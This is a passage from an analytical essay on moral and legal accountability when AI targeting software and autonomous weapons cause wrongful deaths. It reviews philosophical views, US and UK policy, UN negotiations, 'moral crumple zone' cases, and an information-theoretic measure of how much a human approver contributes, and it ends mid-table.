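If Himmelreich is right, investigators may also be looking at too few cases. Suppose two commanders send the same weapon on the same kind of patrol after seeing the same test results. One patrol kills a family and the other hits nothing. Both commanders took the same risk, so they have the same decision to explain. But if investigators open an inquiry only after a death, they will question just one of them.

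### Joint responsibility and too many responsible people

Seumas Miller's *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025) extends the argument from the commander to everyone who knew about the risk. Miller argues that there is no moral responsibility gap, even if there is a legal one. He holds politicians and commanders morally responsible for the unjust harm that results when they deploy a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller published this in April. In an October article, he wrote more cautiously that there is "arguably" no moral gap (Miller, 2025).

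In Miller's account, people act jointly when each intentionally does a part, believing that together they will achieve a shared end. He gives the example of a soldier who reports a man digging, analysts who judge from drone video that the man is laying a bomb, a commander who gives the order and an operator who fires. Each is responsible for their own part, and all are jointly responsible for the killing. Adding another analyst doesn't make the commander less responsible, because joint responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that the group divides up.

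This account fits a drone crew, whose members know what they are doing together, better than it fits an engineer. An engineer who labelled training pictures for a contractor two years earlier may not know that the strike is happening, and probably does not share an end with the crew. Miller includes designers and manufacturers because they knew about the danger. That may well be a reason to blame them, but it seems to make them responsible for creating a risk, as in Himmelreich's argument, rather than for taking part in a joint action.

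Another philosopher, Maximilian Kiener, argues in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* that many people are responsible when AI causes harm. This reverses the usual view, held by defenders of the gap, that nobody is. He agrees that AI creates a serious difficulty, but he thinks the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people in practice.

When a dozen people are involved in a wrongful strike and no one is punished, an outsider may be unable to tell whether none of them is responsible or all of them are, but the remedies would differ. If none is responsible, an army has to give up the machine or find someone willing to accept responsibility in advance. If all are, investigators need a way to compare their faults, decide what each should face, and answer those who say that the others did worse. This second case is close to Thompson's problem of many hands, and it is a more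 hopeful diagnosis than a responsibility gap, since a better procedure might solve it.

### Being responsible without having to answer

Even if these philosophers are right that someone is always morally responsible, there may be no way to hold anyone to account. For example, a commander might use an untested program to pick targets in a crowded city when no regulation requires a test, the records are secret, and the only people who review strikes work for the same commander. Himmelreich, Miller and Kiener could all consider this commander responsible for the resulting deaths, but the commander might never have to explain anything to anyone.

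Miller's drone example allows for this difference between being responsible and having to answer. The whole crew may be morally responsible, but the army's own arrangements make only the commander answerable. Himmelreich argues mainly for answerability, meaning an obligation to explain oneself and perhaps to apologise. That obligation does little for the relatives of the dead if nobody can make the commander speak.

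An officer might also have to answer for a death without being to blame for it. A United States Army regulation that Himmelreich quotes makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". Read literally, that includes mistakes that no commander could have prevented.

Whether anyone deserves blame for a machine's errors still matters to people writing rules. If nobody does, a law that punished someone would produce scapegoats. If somebody does, a missing rule or a lost record is a defect that governments can repair. Miller argues that armies can close supposed gaps by redesigning jobs to include particular duties. Anyone who then neglects a duty can face discipline, civil costs or even criminal punishment. He would consider making a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, possibly including members who only failed to report what others had done, although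 commanders would normally face heavier punishment than subordinates.

### American and British rules

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, rewritten in 2023, requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. For most new autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before fielding.

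This review is a clear example of a rule that makes people answerable, because it attaches senior officials' names to a decision that might otherwise go unattributed in a purchasing process. But the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a stand-alone program that ranks buildings for a commander to approve.

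In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that does cover such programs. One of its seven flagship projects concerns AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Each project has a single accountable leader, but these leaders answer mainly for delivering quickly. Hegseth set them short deadlines, created a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, and told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. If the finished product later helps to kill the wrong people, the strategy may not require a leader who met every deadline to explain it.

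Britain's Ministry of Defence took a broader approach in JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI. The directive covers AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice, over the whole life of a system. It requires major defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee compliance. In the invented clinic strike, nobody had kept the records of the tester who noticed that the program was weak on clinics. Such an officer could have been responsible for making sure those records were kept, and investigators would at least have known whom to ask. But an officer who oversees hundreds of projects may know little about any one of them, and could end up answering for whether the forms were complete rather than whether the program was safe.

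### The talks in Geneva

As of July 2025 there were no binding international rules specifically on military AI, according to AutoPractices (2025), a guide to human involvement in its use. The closest thing was the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on autonomous weapons that an expert group in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS, had been writing. The 18 December 2025 version repeats the 2018 principle that people can't transfer accountability to machines, and adds duties for states.

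Some of these duties are stronger than others. States "must" ensure individual accountability for the use of the weapons and have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law of war, reporting them and taking appropriate action. But they only "should" train their personnel, test the weapons in realistic conditions, provide understandable controls and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The draft would therefore oblige an army to investigate an operator's mistake, but only encourage it to provide controls that could have helped the operator foresee the mistake.

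The draft also prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. This nearly turns the moral argument about unpredictable tools into a rule. A commander who used a weapon with no idea what it would do could break the rule by doing so, even if they didn't foresee the particular deaths that followed.

Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), welcomed the draft's measures on training and controls but insisted that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. If that is right, an army can't make up for a lack of control by making more officers responsible. Himmelreich might reply that the commander's control over whether to deploy the weapon is enough. The dispute is partly about which decision matters most, and a rule could require both a careful decision to deploy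 and some control afterwards.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Before the session, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised the draft for capturing areas where states' views had converged. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the adopted report understated the progress made but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty. Türkiye's delegate disagreed, saying that the references to human control and judgement set no new legal standards and that the group's work shouldn't become a step towards a binding agreement, according to a United Nations transcript.

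A review conference of the treaty took up the question in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority of states at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. At about 2 a.m. on the last morning, delegates were still considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition.

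The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). For now, the conference has created no new binding duty. Even a successful negotiation might have left out much of the software now used in targeting, because the December draft covers only autonomous weapons.

### Authorising behaviour in advance

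Some systems act too quickly for a person to approve each step, while others operate too slowly for a person to stay alert and informed throughout. Devitt proposed in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) that commanders could do the necessary thinking beforehand and record it in an advance control directive. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write down what treatment they would accept if they later became unable to decide.

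For example, a commander might authorise a group of drones to attack missile launchers in one valley for the next six hours, but forbid attacks within 300 metres of anything on the no-strike list. If the drones attack a launcher beside a listed clinic, they have exceeded the authorisation, and investigators might start with the people who built and tested them. If the clinic was missing from the list, the drones stayed within the authorisation, and investigators would look instead at whoever compiled the list and at the commander who relied on it. In both cases they would have a document, written before the attack, that showed what the commander had meant to allow.

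Such a directive is more specific than the blank check that Champagne and Tonkens suggested, because the commander accepts responsibility for behaviour described in advance and not for whatever the machine may do. But the medical comparison is imperfect, because patients accept risks for themselves, whereas commanders impose them on other people. A commander also can't foresee everything the drones might meet in six hours, and one who has to sign 40 directives in a morning may read them no more carefully than a hurried analyst reads a target folder.

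### Which duties carry sanctions

A duty does little for accountability if nothing happens to people who neglect it. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor JSP 936 is a criminal law, so any punishment has to come from other rules.

| Text | Who has duties | Covers software that only advises? | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Designers, senior officials, commanders, operators | Generally no | Military or workplace discipline |
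| January 2026 AI strategy | Project leaders and Pentagon offices | Yes | Mainly management pressure to deliver |
| JSP 936 | Senior AI officers, project teams, users | Yes | Military or workplace discipline |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Mostly states | No | None of its own |
| Existing law of war | States, commanders, fighters | Yes, when they use it in an attack | Criminal trial for war crimes |

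An American court martial can convict service members of disobeying a regulation or neglecting a duty, and the maximum sentence for neglect is higher if someone dies. But a regulation that only gives general guidance may not support a conviction for disobedience. A prosecutor would also struggle to prove that a commander had exercised less than an "appropriate" level of judgement, and would find it easier to show that someone had skipped a specific step, such as a required test or signature. British service law also makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently, so a uniformed AI officer who ignored a clear instruction could in principle face trial.

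The heaviest penalties are for war crimes, including a superior's failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, and these offences long predate the software. The duties automation has added, such as testing a program or overseeing its use, carry milder and less certain penalties, and many of the people who perform them are civilians. An official who approves a flawed system may face no more than workplace discipline, and a contractor's engineer may answer only to an employer. Military courts can try a lieutenant at a screen far more easily than either of them, so even when governments add duties higher up, much of the punishment may still fall on people in uniform close to the strike.

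## The views that automation misplaces blame or changes little

Some critics think the main danger of automation is that someone will still be blamed for a wrongful death, but often the wrong person. A lieutenant at a screen, for example, may be easy to punish without being the person most at fault. Others doubt that automation changes much, because soldiers who kill civilians by honest mistake already go unpunished.

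### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operators protects the machine, because people who have found a human to blame can go on thinking that the technology is sound.

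One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. The computers on this type of Airbus normally override any movement of the controls that would make the aircraft stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. If the computers lose the data they need, the pilots take over without that protection.

During the flight, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and alarms sounded. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit, probably in a panic, pulled back on his control stick and raised the nose. A recorded voice announced a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept raising it. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and they stall at 10. The angle reached 23 degrees and later 41, at which point the computer rejected the reading as invalid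 and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. At one point, one pilot pushed his stick forward while the other pulled back, and the design gave neither of them any way to feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including poor feedback from the aircraft's systems, inadequate training and the crew's responses. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN story that Elish quotes mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

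Elish thinks the rules of aviation encourage this result. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. Nobody certifies how well the pilot and the software work together. If a problem arises from how they interact, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be at fault. Pilots also get less practice at flying by hand, yet American regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. A military equivalent might be a target-ranking program that passes its tests as long as it displays a score and allows three minutes for review, even if that is too little time to review a target.

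The pilots of Flight 447 were partly to blame, and Elish agrees that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. She argues that they received more blame than their share of control justified, though it is hard to say how much would have been right. She limits her claim to how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Her evidence is press coverage of a few well-known accidents, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

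She describes one case in which the operators weren't blamed. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known what was happening, because an error message suggested that the machine hadn't delivered the dose. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Crumple zones seem more likely when the news breaks immediately and someone near the controls appears to have been able to step in. Many wrongful strikes would fit, since the bodies are visible the same day and the software is secret.

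Holland Michel gives the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as another civilian example. In both, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. He writes that humans were blamed, often for political convenience, for failing to respond properly to technical failures that nobody had anticipated. He presents this as the opposite of a drone strike for which no one answers. The pilots weren't the only ones blamed, since American prosecutors later charged Boeing with deceiving regulators about the software. But investigators in those cases had access to the aircraft's design and Boeing's records, and investigators of a military strike may not have similar access.

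An operator in a crumple zone meets four of the five conditions for being answerable, but had no fair chance to know that something was wrong and act on it. Punishing the operator increases the number of people punished without enlarging the accountability surface. It may shrink the surface if investigators stop there instead of questioning the people who designed the system or chose to use it.

### "Cooked" operators

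Devitt applies Elish's idea to soldiers who work with AI. Armies often blame civilian deaths on a few "bad" apples, who kill deliberately, or "mad" apples, who have lost the ability to make decisions. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, good soldiers whose own institution has put them in situations where they can't make good decisions. In her view, people deserve blame only if they understand the situation, can intervene, and are free to make their own decision. The public may still want to punish an operator who meets none of these conditions.

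Devitt's main civilian example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. As Elish also reports, the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Devitt accepts that the driver, who was looking at her phone, could have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the year before. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who monitor a reliable system for hours stop paying attention, so a company has good reason not to rely on one person to stay alert in those conditions.

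The same could happen to an analyst who spends all night checking targets proposed by a program. If 300 in a row have been correct, the analyst may well approve number 301 without looking closely and miss an error. An investigator who looks only at that approval will conclude that the analyst was careless, when a review of the whole shift might show that almost anyone would have missed the error.

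Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The army punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, with removal from command, reprimands, formal counselling and retraining. Nobody higher up took responsibility for the arrangement of people and technology that had led to the attack. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer. The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because those punished included a general as well as the aircrew, so the blame didn't fall only on the people nearest the weapon.

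Operators can also suffer even if no official blames them. Moral injury is the psychological harm people suffer when they feel they have betrayed their own ethical beliefs. Devitt describes two ways that working with AI might cause it. Operators in a crumple zone take on guilt for something the whole system did. Others become "extreme moral witnesses", who watch a target so closely that they feel a bond with the person they then help to kill. She cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6 per cent of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and acknowledges that most remote pilots have neither the disorder nor moral injury. The study covered drones, not AI, so her account of AI is a forecast based on similar work.

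The opposite error is possible too. Devitt cites research suggesting that people who work with humanlike machines feel less responsible and use the machine as a scapegoat. An operator may therefore feel guilty about a death they couldn't have prevented, or feel no guilt about one they could have. She proposes interviewing operators before an army puts a system into service, asking at which points in a decision they felt informed, capable and free to disagree. Their answers wouldn't settle who was responsible, since a feeling of responsibility can be mistaken. But they would create a record, before anyone died, that operators had no real control at a particular step. Commanders who read it and changed nothing would find it harder to blame the operator later.

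### Soldiers' honest mistakes

Heller (2023), a professor of international law who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, argues that a gap in criminal responsibility counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that exists when humans do all the fighting. He accepts that such weapons will sometimes kill civilians in ways that no human intended or expected, and that nobody will then be criminally responsible, which is the gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow. People who worry about missing or misplaced blame often assume that armies did better before automation, but Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons have to show that this is true.

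In Heller's examples of the human gap, a soldier fires at what he takes to be a tank and destroys a Red Cross ambulance, a drone operator mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters, and a soldier shoots a small child because he thinks the child's stuffed animal is a grenade. None of them has committed a war crime if the belief was honest, even if it was grossly negligent. Such mistakes are not unusual. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

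Heller also thinks the problem of many hands may make it easier to convict someone. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know that it couldn't tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. The programmer could be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime even though the officer was innocent. With more people involved, there is a better chance that one of them knew about the flaw. Heller concedes a gap peculiar to autonomous weapons only where the guilty person can't be identified and belongs to a group outside any chain of command, military or civilian, and he expects that to be extremely rare.

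Heller sees no gap as long as at least one person can be held responsible. That test is much cruder than counting the people who are answerable. In the invented clinic strike, that number fell from four to one. Heller would find no gap in either version, but most people would probably agree that something had been lost.

Heller's comparison also concerns criminal responsibility, which is only one form of accountability. A soldier who carelessly destroys an ambulance may not be a war criminal, but can still face a disciplinary board or lose a command, and the punishments after Kunduz were of this kind. If software makes the same mistake, the army has no careless soldier to discipline. It could discipline a careless tester instead, but only if it had given the tester a duty and kept the test records. So even if Heller is right that criminal law treats the two cases alike, automation might still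 reduce accountability below the criminal level, where armies deal with most carelessness.

Heller (2023) also argued that machines may make fewer mistakes. He predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons complied with the law of war better than human soldiers, whose judgement suffers from fear, exhaustion and prejudice. If machines misidentified fewer people, there would be fewer deaths for which no one could be held accountable. Devitt, who is more worried about automation, describes tools that could help reduce such mistakes. An American research centre studied more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and suggested using AI to warn of civilians moving into a target area, detect changes in a scene since the last estimate of civilian harm, catch cases where staff had mistaken one vehicle for another, and recognise protective symbols such as a red cross.

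A warning tool of this kind could also increase accountability. A commander who attacks a hospital can plausibly claim not to have known what it was, but that claim is much harder to make if the software displayed a warning and recorded that someone dismissed it. But if the tool gives 50 false warnings a day, the person who dismissed the real one may be another operator blamed for the system's failure.

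### Whether the gaps do any harm

Heller's argument depends on how many gaps there are. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, questions whether they matter. He doesn't deny that an autonomous machine might cause a death for which nobody deserves blame, but he concludes that this can happen only where everyone took reasonable care and nobody meant any harm. In his example, an engineer builds a vehicle that she can't predict or control, makes no effort to reduce the risks, and sends it out, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is obviously to blame, even though the vehicle acted on its own.

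Those who believe in a responsibility gap must therefore either say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, which is hard to accept, or describe a case in which everybody was careful and the autonomy still affects who is to blame. Königs thinks they haven't yet described such a case.

Sparrow warned that gaps would make prosecutions for war crimes pointless and that armies would fight more recklessly as a result. Königs replies that the gap is too limited to have this effect, because it doesn't protect the careless and the malicious, who are the people who need deterring. A commander who deploys a weapon without asking about its error rate can still face blame, punishment and claims for compensation.

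Königs also rejects Sparrow's view that using a machine for which nobody can answer breaks the rules of just conduct in war. Those rules require an army to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion and to use the least harmful means available. Königs argues that whether an army meets these requirements doesn't depend on whether anyone can answer for a death. Königs responds to Sparrow's point about respect for the enemy by saying that there are other ways to show it, such as a monument or a minute's silence, and that saving even one life matters more than sending the right message.

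The reply about respect is weaker than the one about carelessness. Relatives can't learn from a monument who decided to bomb a house, or why. Königs's discussion of deterrence concerns the blame and punishment that people could justly face, which may be much more than they do face. He also sets aside the problem of many hands because it isn't unique to autonomous machines. In his example, one engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle, while a real strike involves dozens of people who each took some care. If he is right, the moral gap is small, and most of the trouble comes from failures to find careless people and take action against them.

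### Humans and machines in one team

Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, replies directly to Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). She agrees that an accountability gap existed long before AI, but objects that Heller compares human soldiers with autonomous weapons as though armies were choosing between them. Most states intend to combine the two, and human-machine teaming is the "default approach" in Britain's defence AI strategy. In Gaza, Israeli software has proposed targets for humans to approve. Bo thinks the useful question is how such teams work and what goes wrong in them.

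When people and programs work as a team, it may be impossible to classify an error as human or mechanical. People choose and label the training data, so their assumptions enter the program, which then influences what other people notice. For example, a program might score someone who often changes phone numbers as a likely fighter because an engineer assumed that fighters do this. An analyst who sees the high score may then read an ordinary message as suspicious. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", in which a human makes the final mistake but earlier faults in the system made it inevitable. She also warns that courts may blame operators, as some have done after aviation accidents.

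Bo doubts that anyone could do Heller's calculation. There are few statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, and states haven't agreed on an acceptable error rate for machines. A program's accuracy is measured on a sample of data and may not hold in the next war.

Heller (2025) responds in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that some states do use machines to replace soldiers, and he gives the example of a Ukrainian drone that follows its target by itself after locking on. He also argues that psychologists have studied human judgement closely enough to show how often soldiers are likely to err. He does not claim that machines are always better, and he thinks they may need decades to match humans in dense cities, if they ever do. Any state that wants to use an autonomous weapon would have to show that it performs at least as well as soldiers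 in that kind of fighting.

Heller says Bo is right to ask about teams. He adds that people can trust a program too much or too little, accepting bad recommendations or rejecting good ones. If a program is accurate, the human who overrules it may be the cause of the deaths. But his reply is about obeying the law of war, and he doesn't return to the question of who is accountable when a team makes a mistake.

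Bo's objection changes Heller's comparison but doesn't make it useless. One could ask whether a team with software causes more deaths for which no one can be held accountable than a team without it, which is close to what a military has to decide when it buys the software. Her point about missing statistics is harder to answer because it applies to both teams. For now, neither she nor Heller can show which team causes more of these deaths.

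They also disagree about what to do with the human accountability gap. Heller uses it as the standard machines must meet. Bo thinks this accepts too much, because the lack of prosecutions has causes that people could change, such as laws aimed mainly at intended harm and a lack of political will. Calling a death a "mistake" can also hide failures in how an army selects targets. If a defence ministry treats some unexplained mistakes as a normal part of war, it has little reason to demand software that records how a target got onto the list, and once software without those records is in service, the mistakes can't be explained. Holland Michel agrees with Bo. He calls present systems of accountability deeply imperfect and wants new rules to raise the standard for everyone, whether or not they use AI.

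### Less harm with less accountability

Holland Michel warns that a tool can reduce both unintended harm and the chance that anyone will answer for it. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes a year, of which 40 wrongly kill civilians, and someone has to answer for one in four of these errors. The army then adopts software that cuts the error rate from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, but the remaining errors are harder to trace, so someone answers for only one in ten.

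| | Without software | With software | With software and more strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongful strikes | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Someone answers | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Nobody answers | 30 | 9 | 36 |
| Share of wrongful strikes answered for | 25% | 10% | 10% |

If the number of strikes stays the same, the software prevents 30 wrongful strikes a year. Heller could add that the accountability gap has shrunk, because the number of wrongful strikes for which nobody is held accountable has fallen from 30 to 9. Holland Michel could reply that the family of someone killed now has a one in ten chance of seeing anyone held accountable, down from one in four. Both would be right about the figures. Few people would refuse the software to keep the higher percentage, but preventing other deaths doesn't give that family an explanation.

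The last column accounts for growth in the number of strikes, which comparisons of error rates leave out. If the software makes targets so easy to find that the army carries out four times as many strikes, the army can truthfully say that its error rate has fallen by three-quarters. But there are as many wrongful strikes as before, and no one is held accountable for 36 of them, up from 30.

The two quantities may also affect each other over time. Holland Michel notes that a system that behaved predictably in tests can become less predictable in use. If inquiries follow only one wrongful strike in ten, the army may be slow to notice that the error rate has risen from 1 per cent to 3. At 4,000 strikes a year, that would mean 120 wrongful strikes, three times as many as before the army had the software.

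## How much a person who approves a machine's recommendation decides

Governments that use targeting software usually answer critics by pointing to the person who approves each strike. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. Formally that may be correct, but an approver who nearly always agrees with the software changes very little and doesn't decide in the same sense as an officer who studies the evidence alone. If a strike was wrong, the approver contributed to it, because it couldn't have gone ahead without them. It is harder to say how much they contributed, or whether they had a real chance to notice the mistake.

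### The human share as a number

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to calculate how much the human contributes. They ask how well someone who knew only the machine's output could predict what the human and the machine would do together. If the prediction would always be right, the human contributes nothing, and the human's contribution grows as the prediction gets less accurate. They call this contribution causal responsibility and distinguish it from a person's assigned duties, legal liability and moral responsibility.

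The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that a choice between two options can have. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08, because anyone who bets on heads will nearly always win. For a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

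Let X be the operator's decision to strike or not, and Y the machine's recommendation. H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who knows nothing else about the case. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the recommendation. The human share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the total:

Human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

The ratio above is a simplified form of the full formula, for cases where the machine only recommends and the operator makes the final decision. The full formula takes out everything the machine measured, inferred and selected, so it also works for machines that carry out part of the action themselves.

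Suppose a machine recommends a strike in half the cases, and the operator agrees equally often whether it recommends striking or holding back. The operator then also strikes in half the cases, so H(X) is 1, and the human share is the entropy of whether the operator agrees.

| Operator agrees | From agreeing | From disagreeing | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
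| 80% | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

An operator who rejects one recommendation in five has a 0.72 share of the decision, not 0.2, because even occasional rejections make the decisions much harder to predict. The share falls steeply as the agreement rate approaches 100 per cent, so an investigator would need to know whether an analyst agreed 95 or 99 per cent of the time.

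Real target lists complicate the calculation because analysts often see only what the software has listed. Suppose a program scans 1,000 buildings and lists 100, and the analyst, who never sees the other 900, approves 80. If an army counts only the 100 listed buildings, the program's output is the same every time and predicts nothing, so the analyst's share is 1. If it counts all 1,000, the uncertainty that remains once the program's output is known is 0.1 × 0.72, or 0.072, out of a total of 0.40, so the analyst's share is about 0.18. An army that cites how often its analysts reject listed targets therefore leaves out much of the program's influence.

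### When a sensible operator defers

Douer and Meyer also use the formula to predict how large the share should be. They imagine a weapon system that classifies everything in its area as a target or not and asks an operator to authorise or stop each attack. The operator and the machine have separate, imperfect evidence, and each has some ability, called sensitivity, to tell targets from everything else. They assume the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is.

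If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the human share falls below 20 per cent. At three times, it is close to zero. Deferring to the machine is reasonable because it is usually right, and overruling it more often would cause more mistakes. Douer and Meyer conclude that as machines improve, armies may keep humans in the loop to satisfy a rule, even though those humans hardly affect the outcome. They worry that these people could face unjustified legal liability for the results and blame themselves.

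In the model, requiring an operator to approve each attack is equivalent to only letting the operator veto it, because the information is the same in both cases. But the model ignores time. If a distracted operator doesn't respond, the attack is stopped when approval is required but goes ahead when the operator only has a veto, which matters a great deal if there are only seconds to react.

An operator can have a larger share of the decision when they and the machine's designers disagree about values. If the designers worried far more about missing a target than the operator does, the operator has good reason to discount the machine's alerts. Douer and Meyer calculated the operator's share for a machine three times as sensitive as its operator. It was under 10 per cent when both required similar evidence before calling something a target, and between 40 and 50 per cent when their thresholds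 differed by more than a factor of ten.

The prediction also depends on the operator having separate evidence, which an analyst who sees only the software's folder lacks. Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If the model is right, this requirement would raise the human share more than another signature would, as long as the second source doesn't rely on the same intercepted phone call as the AI.

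### Influence and blame

Two operators can have the same share and deserve very different treatment. Suppose the machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. One operator checks every case against separate evidence, reverses all 50 errors and accepts the other 950 recommendations. Another reads nothing and reverses 50 recommendations at random. Both agree with the machine 95 per cent of the time, so by the earlier calculation both have a share of 0.29. But the second operator corrects only two or three errors, by luck, and reverses about 47 correct recommendations. That leaves about 95 errors, nearly twice as many as the machine would have made alone.

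The operator's share measures how much of the outcome an observer can't predict from the machine's recommendation. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, the highest possible. One who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would have a share of 0, because the recommendation would perfectly predict the decisions, though nobody would say that the machine had made them. The share therefore doesn't measure how careful or blameworthy the operator was.

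Douer and Meyer's formula also gives an average over many decisions, while an investigator usually has one death to explain. They contrast it with an older measure for a single past event. A person scores 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to what other people did, that would have made the person's own action decisive. For example, if three officers all vote for a strike that needs two votes, one colleague's vote would have to change before any officer's vote became decisive, so each scores a half. A lone operator who can stop any strike scores 1 for every strike they approve, even if they agree with the machine 99 per cent of the time and have an average share of 0.08. The score of 1 is more relevant to someone investigating a particular strike, while the average is more useful to someone deciding whether the human check is worth having.

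When the operator's share is 0.08, the other 0.92 includes the part played by everyone who built, tuned or chose the machine. A low share for the operator is therefore a reason to look more closely at those people.

Classifying a target correctly also does not settle whether to attack it. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser addresses whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser addresses whether it should. A lawful attack may still divide a coalition or turn a community against the army. An officer who accepts nearly every classification might reject half the strikes for such reasons. That officer would decide a good deal about the war but might still have no way to tell that a building on the list was a clinic.

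### Calculated, measured and felt shares

The formula assumes a perfectly rational operator, so Douer and Meyer (2019) tested it on real people. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 60 students acted as quality inspectors in a factory. Each product appeared on a screen as a rectangle. Defective products tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green square showed how a classification system had judged the product, and the student then accepted or rejected the product. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good product, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

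The researchers made the task harder for half of the students by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Without help, these students could be right at most about 69 per cent of the time, and the others at most about 87 per cent. Every student worked with two systems, one right 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. They completed 100 trials with each, the first 50 mainly for practice, and then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

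| Student | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
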